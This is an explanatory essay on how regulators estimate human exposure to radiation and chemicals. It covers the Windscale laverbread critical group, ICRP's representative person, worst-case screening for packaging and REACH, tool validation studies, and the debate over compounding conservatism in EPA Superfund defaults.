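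Surveys also loosened controls. In *The Disposal of Radioactive Liquid Wastes into Coastal Waters* (1958), John Dunster used five years of measurements from fish, seaweed, the sea bed and shore sand to estimate how much the plant could safely release. After discharges reached 1,000 curies a month and the scientists reassessed their safety factors, the government authorized 10,000. The authorities could allow more because they knew more about the exposed people and no longer needed such wide safety margins to cover what they didn't know.

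Harvesting for laverbread in the Windscale area ended after 1971, when transport difficulties made it uneconomic. Hunt (1997), in *Radiation doses to critical groups since the early 1950s*, reconstructed who was probably most exposed in each period:

| Period | Critical group | Dose per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 to about 1970 | Laverbread eaters in South Wales | About 1 millisievert from 1956 |
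| About 1970 to 1985 | People eating fish and shellfish from near the site | Peak of about 2 millisieverts in 1975–76 |
| From about 1985 | People living on houseboats in the Ribble estuary | About 0.3 millisieverts and falling |

The laverbread figure is uncertain, and some estimates for the 1960s are as high as 4 to 7 millisieverts. The houseboat dwellers' dose came from cesium that the plant had released years earlier and that had settled in the estuary's mud, so even a thorough survey of seafood consumption would not have found them.

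### From the critical group to the representative person

ICRP introduced the critical group as a general method in 1965. Investigators were to find the people whose habits, location or age gave them higher doses than everyone else, study a sample, and compare the sample's average dose with the limit. In 1985 ICRP added that the group would usually contain up to a few tens of people. For conditions far in the future, it could consist of one hypothetical person, an option that became important for the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain.

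The 2005 draft listed three weaknesses of this method: it requires detailed knowledge of local habits, those habits may change during the assessment period, and they may differ between otherwise similar sites, so that two identical plants could end up with different operating rules. Advances in computing also let assessors calculate a distribution of doses instead of one figure. ICRP approved the final text, *Assessing dose of the representative person for the purpose of radiation protection*, in September 2005 and published it in 2006. ICRP now defines the representative person as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people in a group, "excluding extreme habits" (ICRPaedia, *Representative person*, 2019).

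Under the draft, an assessor with good local information would construct this person as before, from the average habits of a small, highly exposed group. Without that information, the assessor could take the 95th percentile from national or regional surveys. For many staple foods this is about three times the average, so if people eat 20 grams of some food a day on average, the assessor would assume about 60. As in EPA's reasonable maximum exposure, not every input should be high. If several foods contribute to the dose, only the dominant one gets the 95th percentile.

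A probabilistic assessment uses the full range of values for each habit. The source passes if a person picked at random from the population would have less than about a 5 percent chance of exceeding the dose constraint, which is a cap on the dose from a single source.

The national percentile makes up for missing local data only for common habits. Far fewer than 5 percent of Britons ate laverbread every day, so the 95th percentile of national consumption would have been zero. A regional survey in South Wales might have found the habit, but only if someone had already thought to look there.

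Britain has continued to survey people. The Health Protection Agency (HPA) considered the representative person equivalent to the critical group, and kept the older term "critical group" when it set general discharge guidelines for small users of radioactive materials. Around nuclear sites, investigators use survey answers to build profiles of what individuals eat and where they spend time. According to *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024*, they calculate a dose for each profile, and the profile with the highest dose becomes the representative person. The highest dose for 2024 was 0.22 millisieverts, at Capenhurst. Sellafield's latest *Environmental Performance Review* also takes its eating and occupancy rates from a habits survey, and Cefas, the government's fisheries science agency, compared local seafood consumption in 2025 with the year before.

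### What excluding extreme habits means

ICRP acknowledged in 1965 that a few people with "dramatically unconventional" habits might receive somewhat higher doses than the critical group. In its 2005 draft, it reasoned that extreme exposures are often brief. The habits that count must be reasonable and sustainable, which generally means a person could keep them up for at least five years. They must also be physically possible together. The same person can't get a full day's calories from farm produce and another from fish, or eat more game than the area could supply.

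The number of people who share a habit therefore matters as much as the habit. One person eating 160 grams of laverbread a day might have counted as an extreme case, but the consumption of a hundred such people determined the discharge limit of a nuclear plant. The draft allowed an exception for a single person's habit if that person or others could reasonably be expected to continue it for a long time.

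People inside the group can exceed the constraint too, because the assessor compares only the group's average dose with it. Once the average is more than a tenth of the constraint, ICRP prefers that the highest dose in the group be no more than three times the lowest. That range allows a factor of about 1.7 on either side of the middle, so if the average just meets the constraint, the most exposed member could exceed it by about 70 percent.

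The 5 percent test leaves out more people as the population grows. In a town of 1,000 it allows nearly 50 people to exceed the constraint, and in a region of a million, nearly 50,000. The draft also specified that the representative person should stand for at most a few tens of people. The two conditions roughly agree for the town but differ greatly for the region, where an assessor who applied only the percentage could overlook a whole community with an unusual diet.

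People in the tail still have some protection, since ICRP also requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the constraint. If an assessment of past doses shows that real people have exceeded the constraint and will probably continue to, the operator and regulator have to decide whether to reduce the source or propose that the people change their habits.

### What knowledge of bodies can supply

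ICRP divides a dose assessment into five stages: describing the source, finding the concentrations in the environment, combining these with people's habits, applying dose coefficients, and adding up the results. An AI system without human models could in principle handle every stage except the one that uses habits. The environmental stage even requires concentrations that do not depend on whether anyone is there. Dose coefficients partly reflect behavior, because breathing rates depend in part on what people do, but ICRP has already fixed those values.

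Such a system could also set bounds on habits from physical limits, such as the 24 hours in a day and the calories an adult needs. At Windscale, it might have determined that *Porphyra* collects ruthenium and that a person could eat it, but not whether anyone did, or how much. If it had cautiously assumed a kilogram of seaweed a day, which nobody ate, instead of the 80 grams that the surveys found, the calculated limit for ruthenium would have been under 5,000 curies a year instead of 58,000. The laverbread eaters would have been safe, but the plant would have had to cut its discharges by more than nine-tenths.

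## How do worst-case screening assumptions work?

A screening assessment is a quick first calculation that uses worst-case assumptions to clear cases that need no further study. Assuming that someone eats a kilogram of seaweed a day would work well for this purpose, though it would be a poor basis for a discharge limit. For the plant at Windscale, that assumption implies a limit of almost 5,000 curies of ruthenium a year. If the operators had wanted to release only 3,000, the authorities could have cleared the ruthenium in seaweed without asking what anyone in South Wales ate. The operators wanted to release far more, so someone had to find out how much seaweed people there were eating.

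### A one-sided test

Screening compares an upper bound on exposure with a level that toxicologists consider safe. If E is the exposure people really receive, B the bound and S the safe level, the reasoning is:

$$E \le B \quad \text{and} \quad B < S \quad \Rightarrow \quad E < S$$

Suppose the safe level is 10 micrograms a day. If the upper bound on exposure is 8, the assessor can end the assessment. If the bound is 40, the real exposure might be 30 or 1, and the calculation doesn't show which is more likely. Failing the screen shows that the case needs a more detailed study, not that anyone is in danger.

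EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types* recommends "bounding estimates" for rapid screening and describes simple calculations of this kind as useful for ruling out routes of exposure. If the result is not good enough for a decision, assessors repeat the calculation with data from the site. They may then use a probabilistic assessment for the inputs that matter most.

All of this depends on E being no larger than B. A bound that is too high leads to an unnecessary study, while one that is too low closes a case that should have stayed open. That second mistake may last for years because nobody has a reason to measure exposure in a closed case. Screening bounds are also not strict upper limits. EPA's bounding estimate combines the highest intake rates with an average body weight, so a small person who drinks a lot could exceed it. Other cautious inputs may make up for this, but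 the method doesn't guarantee it.

### Plastic food packaging

Chemicals in plastic packaging can migrate into food, and the EU limits how many milligrams of certain substances may migrate into each kilogram of food. Regulators can derive such a limit from a tolerable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, but they also need to know how much food people eat that has touched the plastic. They had no such data for most substances, so an EU scientific committee assumed that a person eats up to 1 kilogram of food a day in contact with 6 square decimeters of the plastic, according to a consultation draft from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). That is the surface area of a cube 10 centimeters on a side, which holds a liter of water. The convention also sets the person's weight at 60 kilograms.

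Suppose the tolerable daily intake of an additive is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The limit is then:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 60}{1} = 3 \text{ milligrams per kilogram of food}$$

With 6 square decimeters touching each kilogram, every square decimeter of plastic may release half a milligram.

The default scenario is cautious for most adults because it assumes that a full kilogram of their food touches the same plastic every day and that the plastic always releases as much as the rules allow. This margin helps cover errors elsewhere, such as underestimating the contact area of small packages, which have more surface relative to their contents. A 100-gram cube of food has about 13 square decimeters of surface per kilogram, more than twice the assumed area.

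A bottle-fed infant has much less of this margin. If every feed comes from the same plastic bottle, the assumption that all the food touches the plastic is true. The infant also eats far more for its size. The table shows what happens if the food contains exactly the permitted 3 milligrams per kilogram, counting a milliliter of formula as a gram.

| Consumer | Food per kg of body weight per day | Intake of the additive (mg per kg of body weight) | Multiple of the tolerable intake | Limit this consumer would need (mg per kg of food) |
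| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 kg adult | 17 g | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| Infant | 150 g | 0.45 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Infant under 16 weeks, high intake | 260 g | 0.78 | About 16 | 0.19 |

In 2016, EFSA's experts proposed replacing the single consumption figure of 17 grams per kilogram of body weight with separate figures for four food categories, based on what infants and toddlers eat, according to EFSA's *Food contact materials*. The new figures would be about 9, 5, 3 and 1.2 times the old one. All four are higher, so by EFSA's estimates the old figure was not an upper bound on consumption in any category. EFSA left it to the European Commission to advise on how much protection consumers should have.

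The old convention had been used in place of dietary surveys, but EFSA needed survey data to correct it. Its draft based the new figures on the 95th percentile of consumption in the highest-consuming country, taken from a database of what Europeans eat. For infants, it used the World Health Organization's default for water.

The figure for the youngest infants comes from separate EFSA guidance. Food Safety News' *EU agency looks at substances in food for newborns* (2017) gives 260 milliliters per kilogram a day for the first 16 weeks, when infants are expected to live on breast milk or formula alone. EFSA derived this figure from the 95th percentile of formula consumption. The Food Packaging Forum noted that the guidance also covers packaging and other food contact materials. EFSA's scientists say safe levels set for the general population do not apply to such young infants without further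 consideration, so at this age both the safe level and the exposure bound are in doubt. The last row of the table may therefore understate the problem.

### First-tier estimates under REACH

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to assess exposure to hazardous substances they make or import in quantities of at least 10 tonnes a year. They usually begin with a first-tier estimate, which needs little information and should err on the high side. The European Chemicals Agency described the method for consumer products in a public draft of its *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016). The assessor estimates the exposure from a single use and divides it by the derived no-effect level, the highest exposure people should receive. If the ratio is below 1, no further assessment is needed.

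The starting assumptions include:

- People use the product every day of a 70-year life.
- The exposure from one use counts as if it lasted around the clock.
- Nobody wears gloves, even if the maker supplies them, as with hair dye.
- Nobody opens a window because the label says to.
- With some products, people use more than the recommended amount.

For a small object that a child might swallow, a company can assume that the child swallows it whole and that all of the substance in it comes out. This upper limit on exposure requires no data on how children behave, because the object can't release more of the substance than it contains.

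Other assumptions involve a judgment about behavior. ECHA expects companies to allow for people who wash their hands with dishwashing liquid, but not for people who use wall paint as body paint. It also excludes deliberate abuse, so the bound covers only uses that someone considered foreseeable.

Suppose someone uses 50 grams of a hobby glue that is one-tenth solvent in a closed room of 20 cubic meters. The assessor assumes that all 5,000 milligrams of solvent evaporate at once, which gives a concentration of 250 milligrams per cubic meter. If the no-effect level is 100 milligrams per cubic meter, the ratio of exposure to that level is 2.5 and the glue fails the screen.

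### What a failed screen asks for

One of the company's options is to show that people breathe the vapor for only an hour a day. ECHA's draft allows an adjustment for short exposures to some substances, based on the rule that the cube of the concentration, multiplied by the exposure time, stays constant. An hour is one twenty-fourth of a day, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9, which ECHA rounds to 3. Dividing 250 by 3 gives 83, so the glue passes with a ratio of 0.83. But the company needs evidence that the exposure lasts only an hour, including the time people spend in the room after they put the glue away.

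The company could instead show that people use the glue on no more than 15 days a year. ECHA would then accept a comparison with a no-effect level based on a short animal study, and the company could usually drop a sixfold safety factor. The 15-day limit comes from the fact that a 28-day study covers about 4 percent of a laboratory animal's two-year life, and the same share of a 70-year human life is about 15 days per year. ECHA strongly discourages averaging a rare exposure over the whole year, although EPA's Superfund equation does something similar with its days of contact. For the glue, averaging would divide the dose by 24.

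Both arguments require behavioral data. ECHA points companies to surveys of consumers' habits and to supporting evidence such as how often people buy a product, but acknowledges that many products have no statistics on how often or how long people use them. Some industry associations publish values for their own products, called Specific Consumer Exposure Determinants, which ECHA describes as what an assessor needs for a refined estimate.

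The company can also avoid studying users by changing the product. If it cuts the solvent to 3 percent, the concentration falls to 75 milligrams per cubic meter and the glue passes the original screen. A smaller tube might have the same effect. ECHA favors such changes because it expects relatively few consumers to follow instructions. Better measurements of evaporation or further toxicity tests might also help. But if the company wants to sell the same glue in the same tube, and it still fails after this testing, someone has to study the users. In that case, screening has only postponed the need for behavioral data. Screening removes that need for products that pass, provided that the exposure estimate really is an upper bound.

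### How the estimates compared with measurements

Researchers have tested this mainly in workplaces, where companies use similar first-tier tools to estimate what workers breathe. *How Accurate and Reliable Are Exposure Models?* (Fransman, 2017) reports that companies had submitted around 40,000 substance dossiers under REACH by September 2014. Nobody could have measured exposure for every use in them, so the tools have been hard to do without. The most widely used is the Targeted Risk Assessment (TRA) from ECETOC, an industry research body.

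Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) sponsored the largest test of these tools, the ETEAM project. In *Validation of Lower Tier Exposure Tools Used for REACH*, Van Tongeren, Lamb and colleagues (2017) compared the tools' estimates with nearly 4,000 measurements. They found the tools generally conservative, but not always enough to meet the standard in REACH guidance, which calls for estimates at the 75th or 90th percentile of exposures. A tool that just meets this standard will underestimate 10–25% of exposures, so the standard is well short of a worst case.

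Most of the tools were less conservative when they predicted low exposure. This is a problem for screening because low estimates are the ones that end an assessment. Some of this is unavoidable, since any imprecise tool will sometimes underestimate exposure, and those underestimates tend to be among its low estimates.

ETEAM relied on existing measurements, so the researchers often had to assume unrecorded details. *Evaluation of Exposure Assessment Tools under REACH* (Lee, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) used new measurements from 18 American workplaces, where investigators had also recorded the details the tools require. Six assessors agreed on the inputs without seeing the results. The table gives the percentage of measurements above each tool's estimate for liquids that evaporate fairly easily.

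| Task | Measurements | TRA version 2 | TRA version 3 | EMKG-Expo-Tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 251 (243 for EMKG) | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Applying with a roller or brush | 114 | 39% | 64% | 11% |
| Mixing in batches | 47 | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Dipping and pouring | 45 | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Laboratory use | 15 | 47% | 87% | 0% |

Measured exposure was up to 44 times what version 3 had predicted. The EMKG-Expo-Tool did best, partly because it treats every mixture as the pure chemical. BAuA developed that tool and two BAuA scientists were coauthors, but the measurements came from a US government institute.

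The newer version of TRA was less conservative than the older one. Lee and colleagues suspected that the cause was its more detailed ventilation options, which may overstate how much ventilation reduces exposure. The evidence is inconsistent. In ETEAM's data on similar liquids, 74 percent of measurements exceeded version 3's estimates where the workplace had local exhaust ventilation, such as an extraction hood, and only 9 percent where it had none. In the American data, the figures were 22 percent with local exhaust ventilation and 42 percent without.

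*Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments* (Schlueter and Tischer, 2020) collects other cases in which TRA underestimated exposure. On Dutch construction sites where workers laid plastic floor coatings, 12 of 14 air samples exceeded its estimates, and 10 still did when weaker ventilation and warmer mixing were assumed. In Japan, measured exposure was higher than estimated in 3 of 52 manufacturing tasks but in 27 of 85 painting tasks, all of them on sections of ships' hulls. Both the Japanese and the American results include roller work. In ETEAM's larger collection, only 22 percent of roller and brush measurements exceeded version 3's estimate.

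The estimate also depends on who uses the tool. When the ETEAM project gave different users the same description of a workplace, their estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude, largely because they chose different categories for the same task. Fransman called the project's results "worrisome". Schlueter and Tischer, who work at BAuA, thought this spread was likely to outweigh any overestimation the developers had built in, which would mean that a pass can depend on who filled in the form.

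ECETOC's working group disputed part of this, arguing that some of the data sets were too small to support firm conclusions and that the researchers had assigned some tasks to the wrong categories. Developers have also revised several of the tools since, so the percentages describe older versions. The results are better for consumer products, where first-tier estimates have usually exceeded measured concentrations in air by a wide margin. However, few such measurements exist, and there are hardly any for skin contact or swallowing.

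### Which direction is cautious?

In all these cases the product was the source of the harm, so the assessor knew to err towards more food, more glue and longer exposure. But if a product protects people, the dangerous error is to assume that they use more of it than they do.

To determine a sunscreen's sun protection factor (SPF), for example, manufacturers spread 2 milligrams on each square centimeter of skin, or about a shot glass full for the whole body, according to Consumer Reports' *Get better protection from sunscreen*. According to Cosmetics & Toiletries' *What Should the Minimum Recommended SPF Be to Avoid Sunburn*, they chose that thickness to make testing easier and did not base it on studies of users. *SunSmart Plus*, in the Medical Journal of Australia, considered people unlikely to apply that much, for cosmetic and economic reasons.

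People typically apply about 0.75 milligrams of sunscreen. Medical Xpress' *Research finds that sunscreen users receive less than half the sun protection* (2018) describes a King's College London experiment that measured DNA damage in skin under thinner layers of sunscreen. The lead author told Consumer Reports that at 0.75 milligrams, the protection from a product labeled SPF 50+ fell by about 60 percent. That would reduce an SPF of 50 to about 20. The share of burning radiation that gets through is roughly 1 divided by the SPF, so it would rise from 2 percent to 5 percent.

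Suppose the ingredient that blocks the radiation makes up 5 percent of the sunscreen and is toxic in large amounts. At the laboratory thickness, each square centimeter of skin receives 0.1 milligrams of it, and at the typical thickness less than 0.04. An assessor should assume at least the higher figure when evaluating the risk of poisoning, but the lower figure or less when evaluating the risk of sunburn. Reducing the ingredient to protect people who apply sunscreen thickly also reduces protection for people who apply it thinly, who already have the least.

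ECHA assumes that nobody wears gloves, the most cautious assumption possible. If a regulator assumed that nobody applies sunscreen, every sunscreen would appear equally ineffective. To tell whether one sunscreen protects people better than another, the regulator needs some idea of how thickly people apply it.

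## How cautious are the defaults in practice?

An assessor can know which direction is cautious without knowing how cautious the final estimate is. Superfund estimates multiply several inputs, and when more than one of them is high, the product can be more cautious than any single input, an effect critics call compounding.

### How high values compound

Many exposure factors have lopsided distributions, with most people at fairly low values and a few far above them. A lognormal distribution has this shape. The logarithm of a lognormal factor follows a bell curve, which helps here because multiplying factors means adding their logarithms.

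Suppose that exposure is the product of n factors, that these vary independently from person to person, and that the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. If the assessor sets every factor at its 95th percentile, the logarithm of the product ends up 1.645nσ above its middle. But across real people that logarithm has a standard deviation of only √n × σ, because independent variations partly cancel. Someone who drinks a lot of water does not necessarily stay in one home for decades. The estimate is therefore this many standard deviations above the middle:

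$$z = \frac{1.645\, n\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = 1.645\sqrt{n}$$

| Factors, all at the 95th percentile | z | Percentile of the product | People above the estimate | Estimate ÷ true 95th percentile, σ = 0.5 | Same, σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.64 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 5.2 | 27 |

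The overshoot in the last two columns grows as the factors vary more widely, but the percentile stays the same. With σ at 0.5, the 95th percentile of each factor is 2.3 times its median, and with σ at 1 it is 5.2 times. An estimate from three cautious inputs can therefore be somewhat too high or eight times too high, and in both cases it is at the 99.8th percentile.

Correlation between the factors changes the result. If they always rise and fall together, a person at the 95th percentile of one is at the 95th percentile of all of them, so the product of the 95th-percentile values is also at the 95th percentile. For two factors whose logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the product is at the 97th. Negative correlation makes compounding worse, because hardly anyone is high on both factors.

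Using average values for some inputs also weakens the effect. With four factors of equal spread, two at the 95th percentile and two at the median, z is 2 × 1.645 / √4 = 1.645, which puts the product at exactly the 95th percentile. EPA's method for estimating the reasonable maximum exposure (RME) also mixes high and average inputs, so the algebra alone can't show whether the result is too cautious.

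### What the Superfund simulations found

According to Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, EPA had two targets for Superfund cleanups: a remaining cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people who might be exposed facing a risk above the goal. They argued that EPA then issued methods and exposure factors that overshot these targets by compounding cautious assumptions.

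Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, recounts one of Burmaster and Harris's examples. New Jersey's environmental agency used upper-bound values for three exposure factors and estimated the cancer risk from swallowing soil that contained chloroform at 8.3 in a million. Burmaster and Harris put the 95th percentile of the risk at 0.95 in a million. The state's estimate is nearly nine times higher, which is close to the table's figure for three widely varying factors. If the goal is one in a million, the soil would need cleanup under the state's estimate but not under theirs.

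Their lower figure came from a Monte Carlo simulation, the usual tool for probabilistic assessment. A computer draws a random value for each factor, with common values coming up more often than rare ones, and calculates the exposure. It repeats this many times, each time for a different imaginary person. The 95th percentile is the exposure that 95 percent of these people do not exceed.

Dawoud and Purucker ran such simulations on the standard Superfund equations for residents. They wanted to test the exposure factors alone, so they kept all site-specific and chemical-specific values fixed. They took most of the distributions from published work. Days at home, for example, ranged from 180 to 365 a year, with 345 the most likely, and adult weight averaged 77 kilograms. They divided the result from EPA's defaults by the simulated 95th percentile, so a ratio above 1 means the defaults overshoot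 that percentile.

Five of their results are below. The last column combines their own estimates with calculations from their input distributions.

| Pathway | Effect | Default ÷ simulated 95th percentile | Simulated people at or below the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drinking groundwater | Cancer | 1.6 | About 98% |
| Drinking groundwater | Other | 0.9 | About 94% |
| Swallowing soil, childhood and adulthood combined | Cancer | 3.3 | About 99% |
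| Swallowing soil, adults | Other | 7.2 | 100% |
| Skin contact with soil | Other | 0.7 | About 92% |

Dawoud and Purucker calculated 16 such ratios, and 13 were between 0.7 and 1.8. The other three were larger, and all concern swallowed soil. These results are much milder than the general charge of compounding suggests, although Dawoud and Purucker still called many of the defaults highly conservative. They worked for a contractor that managed contaminated sites for the Department of Energy, and they said openly that less cautious numbers could save money.

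The drinking-water results show how compounding works with real inputs. In the simulated population, drinking two liters a day is at the 88th percentile, living 30 years in one home is at about the 93rd, and 350 days of exposure a year is at about the 94th. Although none of these defaults reaches the 95th percentile, together they put the cancer estimate at about the 98th. How long people stay in their homes accounts for 77 percent of the variation. For effects other than cancer, the assessor averages only over the years of exposure, so those years cancel out of the equation and water intake accounts for 83 percent of the variation. Because the default for water intake is only at the 88th percentile, the estimate for these effects falls slightly short and, unlike the cancer estimate, leaves no margin.

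The ratio of 7.2 for adults who swallow soil comes mostly from two differences in assumptions, not from compounding. EPA assumed that an adult swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day, all from the contaminated site. Dawoud and Purucker capped the amount at 50 milligrams a day and the share from the site at half. Those two caps alone put the default at about four times the largest exposure in the simulation. If the caps are too low, much of the apparent overshoot disappears. The 50-milligram cap rested on a 1987 paper and on studies suggesting that even this figure was probably too high.

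For skin contact, 96 percent of the variation comes from how much soil sticks to each square centimeter of skin. EPA described its value of 1 milligram as an upper bound, but it is at about the 87th percentile of the distribution that Dawoud and Purucker used. One simulated person in 40 received at least about twice the default exposure.

These ratios compare one calculation with another, and nobody measured what any resident took in. The simulations also treated the factors as independent. Dawoud and Purucker thought including correlations would narrow the spread of results. That is right for water intake and body weight, which partly offset each other in the equation. But if people who drink more water also stayed longer in their homes, the spread would widen and the default would cover fewer residents. Some distributions were partly guesswork, such as the one for how much a house shields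 its occupants from radiation in the soil.

### The margin depends on who is being counted

Dawoud and Purucker used residence times for homeowners, but their paper also lists the averages and spreads for other households, so the drinking-water calculation for cancer can be repeated for them. If their residence times are lognormal too, EPA's default of 30 years and two liters is roughly 7 times the 95th percentile for renters, 3.6 times for all households together and 1.1 times for farm households, compared with 1.6 times for owners.

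Estimates of children's soil intake show how much the choice of study matters. In *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, a defense of its methods, EPA (2004) placed the default of 200 milligrams of soil a day for children at only about the 65th percentile. In the analyses behind that percentile, the top tenth of children swallow more than 1,000 milligrams a day. Even if only half of that soil came from a contaminated yard, they would take in at least 2.5 times the default amount. Dawoud and Purucker, who capped children's intake at 500 milligrams a day, found that the default exceeded the 95th percentile by 60 percent, but under the analyses EPA cited, it would fall well below the 95th percentile.

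Protective accuracy is how closely the share of people a default actually protects matches the share it is meant to protect. If EPA aims to cover 95 percent of residents, the drinking-water default comes close for both kinds of harm, at least for homeowners. The skin-contact default leaves about 8 percent unprotected instead of the intended 5. The margin varies with the pathway, the type of harm and the population, and an assessor can find it only by comparing the default with data on what people do.

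The share of people a default covers can also look reasonable when the size of the exposure is far off. The defaults for adult soil ingestion and skin contact cover 100 and 92 percent of the simulated people, but their ratios to the 95th percentile differ by a factor of ten. Part of the disagreement over conservatism comes from people using different measures, since coverage matters most to someone worried about unprotected residents and the ratio matters most to whoever pays for removing the soil.

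### Probabilistic assessment as an alternative

Dawoud and Purucker proposed running the simulations once for each pathway and giving assessors a single multiplier at the 90th or 95th percentile. For cancer risk from drinking water, this would simplify the calculation and replace EPA's 0.0117 liters per kilogram per day with 0.0074, raising permissible concentrations by nearly 60 percent. Permissible concentrations for skin contact with noncancer chemicals would have to fall if EPA chose the 95th percentile. The proposal excludes sites where people live very differently from the national norm.

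EPA approved probabilistic methods in 1997, and in December 2001 it issued Superfund guidance that fits them into a tiered approach. How much modeling an assessor does depends on the decision and the available data. By 2004, EPA had used these methods or was developing them at several sites.

A simulation shows where an estimate lies in the range and which factor contributes most to the spread, so investigators know what to measure next. But hardly anyone can check a simulation by hand, while a default calculation can be checked with a pocket calculator. Poulter worried that this would exclude the public, since companies can hire experts more easily than people living near a Superfund site can. Simulation could also replace disputes over the right single value with disputes over the right distribution.

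Combining variation between people and uncertainty about theories in one distribution can also be misleading. People's water intake varies, but a carcinogen probably either has a safe threshold or doesn't. Poulter compared blending the threshold and no-threshold theories to asking four experts whether a compass needle points north or south. If two choose each direction, a simulation might give east as the result.

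A simulation also cannot settle whether to protect 90 percent of people or 99 percent. More basically, it needs more behavioral data than a default does. It can show how cautious a default is where researchers have studied people's habits, but where they haven't, the assessor would have to invent the distributions.

### Is such caution a fault?

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in the 1980s that conservative risk estimates distort priorities, because money goes to the wrong places when some risks are estimated more cautiously than others. Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins made a similar case about Superfund in the 1990s.

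Suppose the defaults give two sites the same hazard quotient of 3, meaning an intake three times the reference dose. Exposure comes from adults swallowing soil at the first site and from skin contact at the second. The Oak Ridge ratios imply that a person at the 95th percentile of simulated exposure has a hazard quotient of about 0.4 at the first site, well within the safe range, and 4.3 at the second. An agency that had money for only one cleanup would rate the sites equally and might choose the wrong one. If every default overestimated exposure by a factor of three, the ranking would still be correct and officials could allow for the excess. The unevenness of the defaults is therefore a more serious objection than their caution.

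Adam Finkel, who defended "plausible conservatism" in the National Academies review of 1994, thought the charge of excessive caution was poorly documented. He also argued that when an estimate is very uncertain, a few very high possibilities pull the average far above the median. If the median is X and the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction, the average is about 14X, not far below the 90th percentile of 19X. With a factor of 25, the average is about level with the 95th percentile. So an assessor who wants only to avoid underestimating the average needs a high percentile. Finkel concluded that this seriously undermines the charge that cautious assumptions compound. If each 95th percentile is at or below the average, multiplying more of them makes the result less cautious relative to the true average.

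Finkel's argument is valid, but only when uncertainty is very large. For a lognormal quantity, the average exceeds the 95th percentile only if σ is above 3.29, meaning that one standard deviation is a factor of about 27 in either direction. In the Oak Ridge distributions, that factor is about 2.6 for years in one home and 1.6 for water intake. The drinking-water default for cancer is about five times the simulated average. The argument might hold for the potency of a poorly understood chemical, but it does not justify defaults about ordinary household habits.

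Finkel's other reply was that assessors leave things out. People may be exposed in ways nobody suspected, chemicals may make each other more harmful, and some people are more susceptible than others. He expected such factors to raise the risk more often than they lower it, though he granted that they could do either. On the drinking-water pathway, a person 1.6 times as sensitive as the assessor assumed would use up the whole margin. These omissions are a good reason to have a margin, but compounding doesn't make the margin larger where more is unknown. Nothing suggests, for example, that assessors leave out ten times as much about swallowing soil as about touching it. Finkel's argument better supports a margin that an agency chooses and states openly than one that arises by accident.

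The two sides also disagree about how much harm overestimating does. Some critics say that wasted spending makes people poorer and therefore less healthy. Finkel answered that the data behind this claim were controversial and that, at most, the effect would partly offset the more direct harm of regulating too little.

### EPA's answer

EPA wrote its 2004 paper partly to answer comments that critics had sent to the White House budget office. The paper argued that the compounding argument holds only if all inputs vary equally, which they rarely do. When one input varies much more than the others, the value chosen for it largely determines where the estimate falls. EPA said that in most Superfund cases this input is the concentration, for which assessors use a cautious estimate of the average.

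Large differences in the concentrations people meet can dilute the effect of compounding high-end habits. Suppose that σ is 1.5 for concentration and 0.2 for each of two habits. With both habits at the 95th percentile and concentration at its median, the estimate is only at about the 67th percentile. With concentration at the 95th percentile and the habits at their medians, it is at about the 95th. But this dilution occurs only if people differ in the concentration they meet. Families who share a well drink the same water, so their exposures differ only because of their bodies and habits, and the compounding is not diluted. Someone who moves around a patchy site for years will also meet something close to its average concentration, however much the individual soil samples differ.

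EPA also pointed out that a 95th percentile can be lower than the average. In its example, 97 of 100 soil samples contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 and the average is about 19. (EPA's paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 1.947.) Based on a 1997 analysis by Cogliano, EPA expected that adding up the upper-bound risks of several carcinogens would overstate the total risk by a factor of only two or three.

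The deeper disagreement is about how cautious the defaults should be. Burmaster and Harris judged them against a goal of leaving no more than 5 to 10 percent of people above the limit. EPA's paper defines the high end as between the 90th and the 99.9th percentile. In the Oak Ridge distribution for drinking water and cancer, the value at the 99.9th percentile is about seven times the value at the 90th. An estimate at the 98th percentile is more cautious than Burmaster and Harris's goal requires but well within EPA's range.

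EPA conceded that without a detailed uncertainty analysis, nobody can tell where in the plausible range an estimate lies. When it had the data, it has adjusted for some estimates being more cautious than others. For pesticides, it might regulate at the 70th or 80th percentile when field studies clearly overstate workers' exposure, and at the 99.9th when the data closely match what people eat.

### Recent law and policy

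US policy now discourages some kinds of caution. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, directs agencies not to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. The exceptions are broad, and the order doesn't define "overly precautionary" or specify a percentile.

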